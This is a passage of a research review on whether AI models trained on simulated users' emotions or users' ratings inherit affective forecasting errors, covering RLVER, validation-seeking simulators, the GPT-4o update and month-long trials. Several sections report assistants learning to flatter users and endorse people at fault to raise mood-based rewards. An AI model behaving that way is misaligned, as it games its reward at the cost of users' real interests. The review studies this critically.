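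Simulated customers also stay interested for too long. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the start of a real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had another model classify both the real and the simulated message.

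The simulator matched eventual buyers closely, but it matched non-buyers less well. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance and 21.9% showed the customer weighing up the purchase, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of simulated messages. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made its messages less enthusiastic on average, but hardly reduced the difference between buyers and non-buyers. A sales assistant trained on these simulated customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works.

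Simulated users differ from one another in how they react to disagreement. Huang (2026) used real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief (*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*). The table shows how often the next message disputed the assistant's reply.

| Author of the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
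| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It sometimes disagreed when the assistant endorsed the belief Luna was supposed to hold. Its lack of reaction to challenges is partly due to how replies were classified, because it often restated its request instead of openly disagreeing, but Huang found that this didn't explain the whole gap. The Claude figures come from just 200 conversations.

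Labels from a simulator that imitates users poorly are not always worse than labels from real users. If real users mark an assistant down for contradicting them, a simulator that mainly penalizes mistakes could produce less sycophancy. But a developer who uses that simulator to predict how users will feel when an assistant corrects them will get a wrong estimate.

### Predicting what people feel

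Many tests of emotion prediction concern present feelings. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of pictures correlated with people's at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for arousal (how stirring a picture is). Ratings varied less between runs of the model than between people. More uniform labels contain less random noise, but they also lose the variety that lets individual errors cancel out.

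Models do worse when the emotion depends on context. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four models with human annotators who had labelled emotions in short texts. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people often express in set words, but from 0.06 to 0.13 for nervousness.

Annotators can also misread what another person feels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained speech models on observers' labels and tested them on speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and about 0 for how activated the speaker felt. The pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people spoke about something personally important.

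The largest comparison of language models' predictions with people's own reports is *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025). Four models received details about 64,000 people in 64 countries and predicted each person's self-reported life satisfaction. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression.

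All four models overstated how much less satisfied people were if they were unemployed or in poor health. This looks like impact bias, or like the students' overestimate of how much time people with paraplegia spend in a bad mood. But the models understated the effects of income and of feeling free to run one's own life. The survey also compares different people at one time rather than following anyone through losing a job, and the researchers did not collect human forecasts.

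Researchers tested how wording influences the models' predictions by giving them invented research that linked life satisfaction to imaginary things, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. They then asked about things whose descriptions fell between the two in meaning. In three of the four models, the predictions changed gradually with the similarity of the wording, although the invented research had not covered these intermediate cases. A model could likewise learn from people's writing that unemployment is devastating, and so reproduce a common belief about how it feels rather than how people actually feel.

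*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared predictions from models and human raters with what people went on to do in a digital health programme. The models predicted behaviour about as well as the raters did. The paper attributes the remaining error to the gap between imagining an action and carrying it out, which would affect both models and raters. This is the best available hint that models share the limits of human forecasters, though it may not extend to predicting feelings.

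A model that replaces a rater also has to predict what will happen, and many models tend to be optimistic. In Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* (2026), 16 models estimated the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, and a model's score is the amount by which they exceed it, so 70% for success and 40% for failure gives +10. Fourteen models had positive scores, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones.

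A model that answered 55% to every question would score +10, so a positive score does not always mean optimism. Post-training lowered the scores of Qwen models and raised those of Llama models, so two judges could make opposite errors about the same plan. These errors are about outcomes rather than feelings.

### A direct test of impact bias

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that compares a model's predictions with both people's forecasts and their later reports of feeling. Such a study would be fairly simple. Researchers would ask people to forecast their feelings about an event, give a model the same information, and ask those people how they felt afterwards. If $\bar{F}$ is the average forecast, $\bar{E}$ the average later report and $\bar{M}$ the model's average prediction, then

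$$s = \frac{\bar{M}-\bar{E}}{\bar{F}-\bar{E}}$$

places the model between the two. A value near 0 means that it reproduces experienced feelings, and a value near 1 means that it reproduces forecasts. A value well below 0 or above 1 means that it departs from both. If the model predicted 8 for the car buyer, $s$ would be 0.75.

The measure works only where people make a sizeable error on average. In the 2016 election study, the average error about strength was 0.04, so a model that overestimated strength by 0.2 would get an $s$ of 5, from which researchers could learn little about the model. Researchers should therefore ask about frequency and overall mood as well as strength, with the same wording for everyone, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. They should also check whether the predictions track differences between people, since a model could get the average right by predicting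 the same number for everyone.

Both the forecasters and the model would need to know exactly what was going to happen, so that mispredicting the outcome doesn't affect the result. The event should also be more recent than the model's training data, because models may reproduce published experiments from memory, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They also cite a comparison with 156 experiments in which models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

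*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a system that predicts emotions from series of short texts in which people write how they feel that day. Texts like these could supply the later reports of how people felt, but researchers would also need the writers' own earlier forecasts of those feelings.

Because prompt layout changes the ratings so much, the test should include both isolated and side-by-side questions. It should also include separate questions about how the person will predict she will feel and how she will later report feeling. If the model gets both right, it has learned the difference, and a developer can ask for the later feeling explicitly. If it gives the same answer to both, rewording the question is unlikely to help.

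For reward models, how two options are ranked matters most, so researchers could adapt Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, in which most students preferred being able to exchange their poster, even though that made them less satisfied with it. A language model would repeat the students' mistake if it recommended the exchangeable option and correct it if it recommended the final choice. Researchers would have to use new products and wording, because the model's training data may include the original experiment.

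## What does a model learn when a simulated user's emotion is the reward?

Researchers already train assistants on the emotions of simulated users, but nobody has tested whether these emotions reflect the forecasting errors that people make. The assistant talks to a simulated user, a language model scores the user's mood, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies that lead to a good mood.

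When a simulated user's emotion is the reward, the assistant learns the wrong thing if the emotion score differs from what a real person would feel. Even if the score is accurate, the assistant may learn to make people feel better during a conversation but do them little good afterwards.

### Training on recognised happiness

The idea of using emotion as a reward is older than today's language models. Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that rules for machines would always be ambiguous, and that engineers should give machines values instead. He proposed that a simple machine first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into a more intelligent machine as the source of its rewards.

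Hibbard also suggested that machines could learn to predict future human happiness and treat the predictions as values, which would make an affective forecast the reward. He warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, because that could reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in a mailing-list post, *Re: Two draft papers*, that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize happiness better than a person does and no such picture would fool it. He had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement.

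In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that labelled smiles and frowns fit many different concepts, and that the examples don't determine which one a machine will learn. He thought even a perfect smile detector would be dangerous, because while a weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, a powerful one could fix their faces in a permanent smile.

Today's assistants cannot do that, but the argument about the perfect detector applies to them in a milder form. An assistant can improve someone's mood in several ways, some of which don't help with the person's problem.

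Researchers have since trained small systems on real faces. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 17 people watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. Researchers in earlier studies had asked people to teach with their expressions, but these viewers knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions.

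A neural network then learned to use a viewer's face and head movements to predict which reward the taxi had just received. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to work out which objects to seek and which to avoid. It did better than random driving with nine of them, and with seven it came to favour an interpretation that leads to the best possible driving. The network also ranked eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish, and its ranking correlated with the correct one at 0.70.

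The researchers knew what each event was worth to the viewer, so they could train the network to learn how faces look after a gain or a loss. They did not have to assume that a smile means happiness, since people also smile in frustration. The viewers also had little to forecast, because the taxi earned or lost money at once and, as Cui and colleagues note, its actions had no large long-term consequences. But if the car buyer smiles when an assistant recommends a car, her smile partly reflects how much she expects to enjoy the car.

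### How RLVER turns a mood into a reward

*RLVER*, by researchers at Tencent, uses a language model's estimate of the user's mood in place of a face. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, someone may describe a quarrel and ask for an opinion, but privately want to hear that she did nothing wrong. The assistant sees only what she writes. Training then proceeds as follows:

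1. The simulated user opens the conversation and the assistant replies.
2. The language model playing the user works out how the reply would make her feel, writes down her private thoughts, and updates her emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
3. The same model writes her next message to fit her new mood.
4. The conversation ends when she reaches her emotional goal, when her score falls to 0, or after ten turns. Her final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

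The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios. They told it to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, had an average final score of 79.2 on the researchers' benchmark, up from 13.3. The share of conversations that ended at the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. These results put it close to the leading models of June 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed.

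DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users in both training and testing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what pleases DeepSeek-V3, which is not always what pleases people. The gain was smaller in everyday chat, where the average score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, again with simulated users.

The training also changed how the model helped. Praise became much more common, and the best version used what the researchers call deep empathy about eight times as often as before. Advice stayed rare, which the researchers count as a success because they see advice as an easy shortcut that the reward discouraged.

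The timing of the reward suggests a less flattering explanation. A simulated user never leaves the conversation to try the advice, so the reward depends only on how the advice makes her feel when she reads it. By this narrow measure, the best version's advice improved during training. A piece of advice lowered the user's score by about 4 points on average at the start and raised it by the end.

The results also depended on how demanding the simulated users were. A more demanding version hid more of its feelings and accepted 33% of the assistant's strategies, while the easier version accepted 52%. A model trained on the demanding users scored 66.4 on the standard benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the model trained on the easier ones. It did worse even when both models were tested on the demanding users, scoring 44.7 to the other model's 59.6. It also became worse at proposing solutions, probably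 because most of its training conversations never reached the point where a suggestion would have been welcome.

### What "verifiable" means

The word "verifiable" in RLVER's name comes from training on subjects such as mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. *RLVER* applies the term to emotion scores because the simulator derives each change in score from the user's persona and goals and from the conversation, through reasoning that a researcher can read. The paper also calls the scores deterministic, meaning that the same inputs should produce the same score.

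A repeatable score can still be wrong. Suppose the simulator puts the car buyer's mood at 85 every time, but a real buyer in the same conversation would report 60. To find the error, researchers would have to compare the simulator's score with what a real buyer said she felt.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), which introduced the simulator, reports a different check, in which DeepSeek-V3 read the simulated users' private thoughts and judged how well they matched 12 statements from the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship. These judgements correlated with the emotion scores at 0.82. But DeepSeek-V3 was also the default model for writing the thoughts and setting the scores. The correlation is good evidence that the model is consistent with itself, but it would be just as high if the thoughts and scores were wrong in the same way.

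In a later audit, *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguished improving a user's mood from keeping track of it. They ran 480 conversations with simulated users who escalated conflicts, gaslit the assistant or demanded unconditional validation. The RLVER model that reasons before replying had an average final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. It also detected hidden intentions 47% more often.

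However, the two models did not differ significantly on a measure of how well they tracked the user's emotional state (p = 0.65). This doesn't rule out a small improvement, and S K and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of simulators. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to raise a mood score without becoming noticeably better at tracking what the user feels.

### Users who privately want validation

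In RLVER's training set, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly hope the assistant will tell them they were not to blame. To test what a model learns from these validation-seeking users, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B in RLVER's environment, with a newer model playing the users. The training differed between copies only in the share of validation-seeking users, which ranged from 0% to 50%.

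They then gave each copy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Other language models read the replies and counted one as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. To check these judgments, two people labelled 150 of the replies. Where the two people agreed, the two main judge models matched them at least 96% of the time.

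Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without any validation-seekers left the rate almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3.1 points according to one judge model and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty barely reduced the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. In some tests, the researchers added a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11.1 points with this request and by 12.7 points without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With a third, more lenient judge model, the effect among posters who asked for honesty was smaller, at about 1.1 points for each extra 10 points of validation-seekers.

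The assistant could not easily tell which users wanted validation, because users' opening messages predicted their goals with only 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A policy that cannot tell users apart has to find replies that work well on average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context would predict. During training, the assistant's rate of endorsing users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour also rose, from 71% to 92%.

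When the researchers told the assistant each user's goal during training, it learned to adjust its responses to that goal. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained model did. Its endorsements were still no better a guide to who was at fault.

### A lower bar with the same discrimination

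A model could come to endorse more people who are at fault in two ways. It could get worse at recognising fault, or it could recognise fault as well as before but lower its standard for endorsing someone. Similarly, a teacher who lowers the pass mark passes more weak students, even if she judges their work as well as before.

Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal-detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. If $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

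$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

Discrimination, $d'$, measures how differently the model treats the two groups, and the criterion, $c$, measures how high the bar for endorsement is. The first row of the table uses the untrained model's rates, and the other two show what each kind of change would look like.

| Case | Endorses not at fault | Endorses at fault | $d'$ | $c$ |
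|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar, same discrimination | 77% | 52% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Worse discrimination | 61% | 52% | 0.23 | −0.16 |

The experiment's results closely matched the second row. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered $c$ by 0.46 according to one judge model and 0.69 according to the other. Discrimination did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The trained models still distinguished between the two groups, but endorsed both more often.

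This suggests that more training on recognising fault would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check the mix of simulated users, or add some who reward the model for challenging them. They also tried penalising endorsement directly, but the results varied too much between runs for them to recommend it.

Ordinary benchmarks did not detect the change. One measure of validation did not rise because it counted warm replies that also named the poster's fault. Scores on a test of emotional intelligence were not clearly related to the share of validation-seekers.

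The researchers also tested publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. For Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted the effect for two models in advance, and it clearly appeared in only one. These models also differ from their base models in data, reward and training method, so the comparison can't establish that validation-seeking users caused the change.

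The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence, but it mainly covers one small model and one family of simulated users. Whether real users would have the same effect is unknown.

### Would a more accurate simulator help?

Even if a developer replaced the simulated users in this experiment with perfect copies of real people, someone who wants to hear that she did nothing wrong would presumably still feel better when an assistant said so. Her score would be correct, and the assistant would still learn to lower its standards. The experiment is therefore evidence about choosing end-of-conversation mood as the target and combining users who want different things, not evidence of an affective forecasting error.

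In another test that supports this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation from a model that was not given the user's profile or emotion score. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion reward. Most of the effect probably remained because the rating model still had the users' messages, which showed how pleased they were.

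The scarcity of advice in RLVER may also be a problem with the training target, because advice usually helps later. A better simulator would help more with doubts about whether the score matches a person's feelings at the time, but even that error would concern the user's present mood. No one in these studies predicted a feeling and later reported what they actually felt, so none of the studies measured impact bias.

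Users' forecasting errors can still affect the reward through their mood. When an assistant helps the angry employee write her resignation letter, she may feel triumphant because she expects to be glad she sent it. Even if a simulator correctly scores her mood at 90, that score would partly reflect her mistaken forecast.

### Rewards that look further ahead

Some researchers try to avoid short-sightedness by simulating what happens after a reply. Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs*, generated several replies to the same message and simulated the rest of the conversation for each. One model played the assistant, another the user, and a third acted as a critic that judged whether the user's emotional problem had been resolved. If the critic's last score is $s$ and the simulation took $T$ turns, the reply earns

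$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(s + \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

The second term rewards speed. A conversation that ends with a score of 0.6 after two turns receives a reward of 0.55, while one that ends with 0.8 after eight turns receives 0.46. If both scores are high enough to end the simulation, the quicker but less complete resolution receives the higher reward.

A small reward model learned to predict yes-or-no labels derived from these rewards, and the assistant was then trained with that model. On one dataset, the share of simulated users whose problem the assistant resolved within the turn limit rose from 26.5% to 41.5%. With an untrained reward model instead, it was 18.5%, so the labels mattered. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology preferred the trained assistant to the strongest alternative in 74% of comparisons.

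Yang and colleagues wanted to train for lasting emotional benefit, but their simulations end when the conversation ends. They acknowledge they did not measure changes in real users' emotions.

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look only one message ahead. A simulated user reacts to each possible reply, and another model ranks the replies and explains what went wrong with the worst one. The researchers call this hindsight feedback, although the user has not yet acted on anything. They hoped to discourage stock phrases of sympathy that score well with experts but leave people unmoved. On a five-point scale of mood improvement, the method raised three models' scores by 0.05 to 0.11 points over their untrained versions.

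Looking further ahead has a cost, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, describe mathematically. Suppose each step of a conversation has a reward no larger than $R$, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. Ignoring everything after $n$ steps then changes the estimated value of a reply by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}R.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $R$ at 1, the limit is 8.1 after two steps and 3.5 after ten. But the formula assumes the simulated steps are correct. Each predicted reaction builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and the researchers kept their simulations short. In their own comparison on everyday emotional conversations, RLVER scored 4.74 for the user's emotional outcome, Yang and colleagues' method scored 4.71, and the untrained model scored 4.58. Looking ahead within the conversation made little difference in this comparison,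 though the two methods also differ in other ways.

A simulation would have to continue well beyond the conversation to favour advice with lasting benefits. In the earlier example, the theme park gave a big lift that faded within days, and the choir gave a smaller one that lasted for weeks. After one day, the theme park's total benefit is 5.8 and the choir's is 2.9. The choir's total overtakes the theme park's only after about four days.

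A developer who simulated those four days would need a model to predict how quickly each pleasure fades. That is an affective forecast about duration, which people often misjudge.

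## Do users' ratings of AI assistants match how they feel later?

Researchers can ask real users to rate an assistant and later ask them how they are. In several trials, people enjoyed talking to a warm or flattering assistant but were no better off weeks later, and in one they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

This looks like an affective forecasting error, but most of the trials didn't include forecasts from participants. In the few studies that did, people tended to expect too little from an AI system.

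### High ratings for risky conversations

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. It looked for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement. An assistant might confirm a false belief, give a moral verdict that the user simply adopts, or script a personal decision, such as a message to an ex-partner. A language model classified the conversations to protect privacy.

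In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases of each of the three problems occurred less than once per 1,000. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the problems.

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall.

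The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Users still rated conversations above average when they had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that was not really theirs. In the December sample, for example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me".

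The researchers compared different conversations and did not follow anyone's rating over time, so the result does not show approval turning into regret. They also used expressions of regret to identify many of the harmful cases, so the low ratings in that category are partly due to how the cases were selected. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not appear in the category.

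The users who adopted false beliefs were wrong about facts, which is closest to outcome misprediction. The researchers could not tell whether the regretted messages came from outcome misprediction or affective forecasting errors, because they had no record of what users expected. Suppose a user sends her ex-partner a message that Claude wrote. If she expected a kind reply and he blocked her, she mispredicted the outcome. If he replied as she expected but she felt like a fraud, she made an affective forecasting error.

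Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models shared the users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of risky ones much, so the reward model neither strongly favoured such answers nor filtered them out. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

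### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI withdrew the update because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the clicks weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

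For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.6 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

OpenAI's explanation is an informed judgement about the cause, not an experimental result. Users may have believed false flattery and so mispredicted the outcome, or they may have clicked just because the compliment briefly pleased them.

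Bo and colleagues tested the effect of false agreement on 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student had to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When interviewed, 71% said they had noticed no difference.

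These students misjudged an outcome (how much the chatbot had helped them) rather than their feelings. With so few students, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

### A month with a friendlier assistant

To find out whether a good first impression lasts, researchers need to ask the same people repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

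The researchers created five versions of the model by adjusting its internal activity, then randomly assigned people to them. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. The table shows how much higher the friendlier versions scored than the colder ones.

| Measure | Advantage of friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points out of 100 |
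| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | 2.5 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | 0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The friendlier versions' advantage in engagement shrank because people grew tired of them and came to like the colder versions more. The improvement in mood also faded. The trial was large enough to make a substantial benefit to emotional health unlikely, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

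The topic of conversation had a similar effect. People who discussed personal and emotional matters found their first conversation more likeable than people who discussed British politics did. After a month, however, their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of friendly behaviour. Whoever uses the first rating to predict later ones makes this error. The participants rated only the conversation they had just had, and nobody asked them how much they would enjoy the twentieth. Their first ratings may have been accurate reports of enjoyment that later faded.

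The friendlier versions were still ahead on engagement at the twentieth conversation, so a reward model trained on first-day ratings would rank the versions correctly but make the gap almost three times too large. As with raters who exaggerate every pleasure by the same factor, this matters when developers weigh the reward against something else. For developers who want to improve emotional health, the ratings suggest a difference between the versions that the trial did not find.

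Some results hint at mistaken forecasts. People who used the friendlier versions became more interested in seeking AI companionship. About 23% of all participants grew sadder about their conversations ending while liking the assistant less. They may have expected more pleasure from the next conversation than they got. But people can also want something without expecting to enjoy it, as some smokers do, and the researchers did not ask participants what they expected.

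### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery in a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Most participants discussed personal matters every other day with an AI system that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on their group. A fourth group used no AI.

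People who used the sycophantic system felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. But they rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions lower, at an average of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

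The researchers suggest that the sycophantic system made human company look worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on social satisfaction, though this analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

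Mood after each conversation stayed level or declined only slightly over the three weeks. The downside appeared in another part of people's lives, which a rating of the conversation does not cover. A user could correctly report that a chat had cheered her up and also be a little less satisfied with her friends.

The two answers can't reveal a forecasting error because one is about a conversation with an AI and the other is about time spent with people. Levine and colleagues raised a similar objection to studies that ask people about an event and later about their happiness in general. To find an error, Ibrahim and colleagues would have had to ask users how satisfied they expected to be with their social lives.

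In a separate experiment, 592 people talked with a sycophantic or neutral system, then predicted how a conversation about the same problem with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic system expected to need more effort to be understood than those who had used the neutral one, by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers did not check whether the later conversations took more effort, so we don't know whether these forecasts were accurate.

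People may choose sycophancy even when they can compare it with other styles. In another of the experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three systems without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

### Forecasts of talking to an AI

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct comparison between forecasts and feelings. They asked people how lonely and connected they would feel after a 15-minute activity, and asked the same questions afterwards. The table combines the answers into one score from 0 to 100, where higher means lonelier.

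| Activity | Expected | Felt |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Talking to another person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People felt less lonely than they had expected after talking to either chatbot or watching YouTube. For talking to a person or doing nothing, the differences between what people expected and how they felt were small enough to be chance. Each group had only 32 to 58 people, and the second row includes only those the chatbot had fooled. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension check, but including them did not change the main results.

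De Freitas and colleagues call this an affective forecasting error. It might also be an outcome misprediction, since someone who expects stilted, repetitive replies will expect little comfort. The researchers ran the experiment in April 2023, when many people had little idea how well a chatbot could talk. But people also underestimated YouTube, which most of them presumably knew well, so unfamiliarity probably isn't the whole explanation.

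A second study a year later found a much smaller difference. In it, 246 people imagined talking to an AI companion every day for a week and predicted that each session would reduce their loneliness by an average of 4.37 points. Another 314 people had the conversations, and their loneliness fell by an average of 5.91 points per session.

The researchers report this as a significant underestimate, but their test treats each person's seven answers as if they came from seven people. When they accounted for repeated answers in another analysis, they found no reliable difference (p = 0.17). The study is therefore weak evidence that people expect too little, though it gives no sign that they expect too much.

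*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also compared expectations with experience. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional event and rated how much support they expected from an AI and from a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the event with one or the other for five minutes.

The 529 people who talked to an AI reported 0.91 standard deviations more emotional support than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger reported about as much as they had expected, on average, but those who had wanted a human partner and got one reported 0.38 standard deviations less.

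People predicted how supportive a partner would be, so their predictions mix what they expected the partner to say with how they expected to feel about it. The AI systems may have written better replies than people expected, in which case people would again have mispredicted the outcome. Either way, the error was in the opposite direction to impact bias.

The ratings also depended on what people had wanted. Those who had chosen an AI rated it higher than those who had hoped for a human, although another language model scored its replies as equally empathetic in both groups. A reward model without data on what users had hoped for could wrongly attribute this difference to the replies.

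### How long the comfort lasts

Neither set of forecasts extended beyond the end of a conversation. A user could correctly predict that a chat will comfort her tonight but be wrong about how she will feel next month.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year university students did one of three things each day for two weeks. They chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, texted a student they did not know, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end.

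According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal. A thumbs-up at that moment would have accurately reflected their mood, but the better mood did not lead to lower loneliness. The researchers did not ask students to predict how they would feel later, and they caution that the chatbot might help people who are more isolated.

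Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The change occurred mainly among those the researchers had told to discuss personal topics or anything they liked.

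Some of these people may have learned that they had underestimated ChatGPT, as people did in the shorter experiments. Others may have grown used to easy reassurance. The published comparison covers people's preferences but not their forecasts or later feelings, so it can't show whether their new choices were better for them.

The researchers in these trials never asked users at the end of a conversation how they expected to feel about it weeks later. Most of the trials would become tests of affective forecasting if they included that question and a follow-up weeks later about how users actually felt.

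### Should developers stop relying on immediate ratings?

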